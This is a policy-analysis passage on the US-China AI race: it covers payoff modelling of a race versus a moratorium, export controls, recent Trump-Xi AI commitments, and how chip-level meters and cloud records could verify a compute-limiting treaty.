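Whether self-interest favours cooperation depends on how much a state loses by coming second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose between racing and a moratorium, and sets safety at 0.85 for a state that races. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, so *W* is the loss from coming second. In a simplified version, a race brings a 15% chance of disaster, which is worth 0 to both states. A state that races alone always wins, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning.

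| What the two states do | Value to the first state if *W* is 0.2 | Value to the first state if *W* is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Only the first races | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Only the second races | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Both race | 0.77 | 0.60 |

If *W* is 0.2, a state does best to pause as long as it trusts the other to pause too. If *W* is 0.6, it does best to race whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The best choice changes at a *W* of 0.3. Much of the disagreement about cooperation is therefore about how bad it would be to come second in AI.

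Suppose the leading state would have an 80% chance of winning after a joint pause. It would break the pause only if *W* were above 0.75, because it expects to win anyway. The trailing state would be tempted to break it at any *W* above about 0.19, provided it could overtake by racing alone. A large American lead could therefore make Washington more willing to accept a moratorium and Beijing less willing to keep one.

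*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a frightening danger would not necessarily stop the race. An AI disaster would harm winner and loser alike. If a state thinks its rival will race regardless, and that joining in won't change the chance of disaster, it expects the same harm from a disaster whether or not it races, so only the prize affects its decision. In the table, too, racing is better than pausing at either value of *W* if the other state races.

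Amodei told ChinaTalk that only very strong evidence of a threat to every country could make the two powers hold back, and he urged people who want a pause to focus mainly on finding such evidence. It would help most if each government could also see the other respond to it. Otherwise, both might believe the danger is real and still keep racing.

### Containment and equal access

Beijing has reasons to distrust an American proposal to slow down. Amodei's plan would keep the export controls during negotiations with China, and he wants democracies to keep as large a lead as possible. A freeze at today's positions would also leave American companies ahead. The Communist Party's Global Times, quoted by Alberto, called the plan an attempt to curb China "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

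In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government declared that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. It also opposed exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains.

Equal access to chips would remove the lead that Amodei thinks makes caution possible. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a gap of zero leaves the leader no room for safety unless enmity is also zero. But the model also provides an argument for Beijing's position if export controls make the two governments more hostile. Suppose controls widen the gap from 0.2 to 0.4 and raise enmity from 0.5 to 1. The leader's safety stays at 0.4 despite the wider gap. It is hard to measure how much hostility the chip controls have caused, since the two countries also quarrel over tariffs and Taiwan.

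### What chip controls have done for agreements

In early 2025 Amodei had heard that Chinese officials showed little interest when American delegations raised AI safety. Contacts were much closer by September 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Washington. They set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both steps, Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. Xi said at the White House the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

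On 16 November the United States restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips. Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that the administration gave no details or timetable.

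The timing is good evidence that chip controls don't prevent talks about AI, but there is much less evidence that the controls have helped. None of these commitments limits how fast either country develops AI or lets inspectors into a data centre, and neither government has publicly linked the commitments to chip access. When the US traded away technology controls in 2025, it did so mainly to get minerals.

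The American offer may also be worth less than it appears. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it wants to build its own chips. Threatening to withhold a product that Beijing itself restricts gives Washington little leverage. China would value EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory more, but supplying them would weaken the American lead for many years.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a bargain in which the country behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) supports a similar exchange, in which states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and get help with civilian nuclear power. When the rewards of leading are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. A plausible reason is that a leader barely ahead has too little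 to offer, and one far ahead doesn't fear its rival enough to make a deal. Trump rejected the basic idea in September, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

Rented computing power might be the easiest thing to trade, because the United States could withdraw it if China broke its promises. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei similarly distinguished between chips that a foreign customer holds and chips that a cloud company can switch off at once. Under the November rule, BIS could try such a trade by, for example, approving a Chinese developer's use of a data centre in Johor on condition that independent evaluators test the developer's models.

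### Using chips to check an agreement

An agreement to slow down would need a way to detect cheating. Chips are easier to monitor than data or algorithms because large training runs need buildings full of them and a lot of electricity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of using hardware to monitor AI, verify what developers report or enforce limits.

Some of these methods already work if the data centre cooperates. Cloud companies record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. In tests, programs that examined power use, network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95% accuracy. But researchers haven't systematically tested these programs against operators who disguise their work, and the programs are less accurate when a developer splits a training run among several cloud companies. Power meters and infrared images can reveal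 a large data centre, but they can't distinguish training an AI model from simulating the climate.

A meter inside each chip would be harder to fool. One design places small security blocks across the chip, and each block subtracts from an allowance as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until it receives a new licence. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up

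40,000 × 10,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

of the transistors in an H100. Nvidia's chips already count their operations, but the counters are for finding faults, and an operator could tamper with them through the chip's built-in software.

Ansari finds that the methods a treaty would need most are the least developed. Meters that resist tampering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Counting from April 2026, they would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034, after many forecasters expect transformative AI. Ansari suggests aiming for chips that reveal tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, instead of chips that nobody can tamper with.

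The American and allied lead could at first make a treaty easier to monitor, because governments could get meters into most new chips by regulating the few companies that design and make them. But China would be very unlikely to accept a switch that only Washington controlled, and Huawei would have to put equivalent meters into its own chips. Inspectors would also have to account for millions of older and smuggled chips that have no meters. As China makes more of its own chips, American control over Nvidia and TSMC will cover a smaller share of the chips a treaty would have to monitor.

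Restrictions on Chinese companies renting computing power in foreign data centres may already be making it harder to verify a future agreement. Cloud records are among the most usable evidence available today, and companies that move to domestic data centres will no longer generate them abroad. The restrictions may still be worthwhile if they widen the lead enough, but an administration that wanted an agreement would have to weigh that gain against the lost evidence.

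Better algorithms would gradually weaken any fixed limit on the computing power used for training. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. About 3,200 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed could perform 10^25 operations in three months. If the computing power needed for the same result fell threefold a year, about 360 H100s could achieve that result in the same time two years later. Inspectors would then have to look for a few racks of servers instead of a large hall. Governments would therefore need to lower the limit regularly or monitor how chips are used as well as how many there are.
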